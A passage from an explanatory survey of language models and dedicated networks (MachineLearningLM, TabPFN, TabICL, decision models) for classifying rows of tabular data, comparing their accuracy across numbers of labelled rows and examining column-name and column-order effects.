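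Training directly on such tables can fail, because many have so little pattern that the best strategy is to always give the most common answer. Dong and colleagues therefore dropped every table on which a random forest, an average of many decision trees, did no better than chance. For the first million tables, they also kept only the rows that the forest classified correctly. The base model was Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions.

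| Solved rows | Qwen 2.5 before training | MachineLearningLM | GPT-5 mini | Random forest | TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 51.8 | 58.4 | 57.8 | 59.1 | 57.4 |
| 32 | 55.6 | 66.7 | 60.2 | 68.0 | 68.6 |
| 128 | 58.6 | 72.0 | 61.0 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| 512 | 60.1 | 75.3 | 62.5 | 77.7 | 80.9 |

*Mean accuracy in per cent on real tables without column names, 2025. TabICL is a neural network made for tables.*

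The trained model's lead over the same model before training grows from 6.6 points with 8 solved rows to 15.2 with 512. If the training had taught only the answer format, the lead would have shrunk as rows were added. GPT-5 mini gained less than 5 points from 504 additional rows. Its general training evidently hadn't taught it to find a statistical pattern in hundreds of rows of figures, while a much smaller model learned to do this quite well from 3 million meaningless tables. Those tables are probably further in content from their test tasks than any other training pool in this literature, although the form of the problem is identical.

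MachineLearningLM is less impressive as a table classifier. A random forest of only 30 trees, which trains on an ordinary computer, beat it at every size, and TabICL was 5.6 points ahead of it at 512 rows. Leaving out the column names kept the comparison clean but also removed the one advantage a language model has.

### TabPFN and TabICL

Both of these networks learn from made-up tables too, but they are not language models and know no words. TabPFN came first, and Dong and colleagues took their table generator from TabICL. In training, the network gets the labelled rows of a table and some unlabelled ones, and it learns to make the right labels probable. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, write the quantity to minimise as

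$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[-\log q_\theta(y_{\text{test}} \mid x_{\text{test}}, D_{\text{train}})\right],$$

averaged over randomly generated tables D. This is MetaICL's objective with table rows in place of texts. On a new table the network needs no training at all. It reads the labelled rows and the new ones together and returns probabilities.

A language model receives a table as a sequence of tokens, so the order of the columns matters and a number may be split into pieces. TabPFN and TabICL instead take numerical values directly. The second version of TabPFN gives each cell its own representation and alternates between comparing cells along a row and down a column. TabICL first condenses each row into one vector and then compares rows, which takes less computation on long tables.

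That makes these networks small. The latest TabICL has 28 million parameters, against 7 billion for MachineLearningLM, and took 24.5 days to train on one graphics processor, roughly a tenth of MachineLearningLM's computing time. The first TabPFN handled tables of up to 1,000 rows. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by TabPFN's developers, the second version handled up to 10,000 rows and was the first such network to beat carefully tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks. By version 2.5, the limit was 100,000 rows.

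Networks like TabICL need labelled rows because they don't use the meaning of column names such as "age", but they don't need many. In the test by Dong and colleagues, TabICL was slightly behind MachineLearningLM and GPT-5 mini with 8 labelled rows and ahead of both from 16 rows on. Qu and colleagues likewise note that language models adapted to tables fall behind networks of this kind once there is enough labelled data.

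### Current models on the same tables

Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, tested current models on ten tables from TabLLM and a later project. With no labelled rows, the average macro F1 was 62.5 for GPT-6 Luna, 52.2 for Qwen3.8 (27 billion parameters) and 44.0 for Llama 3.3 (70 billion). The best conventional classifier, trained on all the labelled data, reached 80.0. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning switched off, so a current model could score higher. However, the tables are old and public, so part of GPT-6 Luna's score may come from memorized data.

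Their main subject is a new kind of model, the decision model, which returns a probability for every allowed answer and writes no text. It does roughly what rank classification does, but in one step. Two decision models, Clef and Kev-27B, started from Qwen3.8. Without examples, they scored 58.4 and 55.2, while Qwen3.8 scored 52.2, so training a general model to make decisions helped on table rows. The comparison is imperfect because the decision models got 16 rows per request and Qwen3.8 got only one.

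| Labelled rows | Clef | Kev-27B | GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Best of eight trained classifiers | TabPFN-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.4 | 55.1 | 61.2 | – | – |
| 4 | 60.0 | 59.0 | 59.6 | 55.2 | 51.5 |
| 16 | 61.7 | 62.7 | 60.4 | 58.7 | 59.5 |
| 64 | 68.2 | 69.3 | 65.4 | 69.4 | 70.8 |
| As many as fit (30 to 681) | 70.6 | 73.0 | 69.9 | 76.3 | 77.8 |

*Macro F1 × 100, 2026. Every method in a row used the same labelled examples.*

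TabPFN overtook TabLLM at between 8 and 16 labelled rows. Competing methods overtake Tabula-8B somewhere between 16 and 64. Language models improved a great deal between the two papers, but so did the competing methods, so the crossover point has moved less than one might have expected.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated TabLLM's test of the column names. Without the names, GPT-6 Luna fell from 62.5 to 49.4, and with the names attached to the wrong columns it fell to 46.2. The correct names therefore added 13 points, more than the decision models gained from 16 labelled rows. In MachineLearningLM's test, which removed the names and supplied hundreds of labelled rows, GPT-5 mini stayed around 60 per cent while TabICL climbed to 81. A language model does well on a table when the answer follows from general knowledge about jobs, degrees or illnesses. When the answer depends on a combination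 of measurements that nobody has written about, such as the position of pieces in a board game, the model has only the labelled rows to learn from, and it uses them poorly.

Writing a row as text also gives its columns an order that the table doesn't have. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the columns, Qwen3.8 changed its answer on 20 per cent of the rows, against 1 per cent when they sent the identical request twice. Nearly a third of its answers changed under at least one of six harmless rewrites, such as a different column order or a list in place of an array. Its average score barely changed when the columns were shuffled, because the changes fell mostly on borderline rows and corrected about as many answers as they made wrong. A benchmark wouldn't show this instability, but it could matter to an applicant whose loan depends on the column order. The decision models were no steadier,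 although their probabilities helped identify which answers were likely to change. Among the quarter of rows where Clef was most confident, a rewrite changed the answer on only 1.4 per cent.
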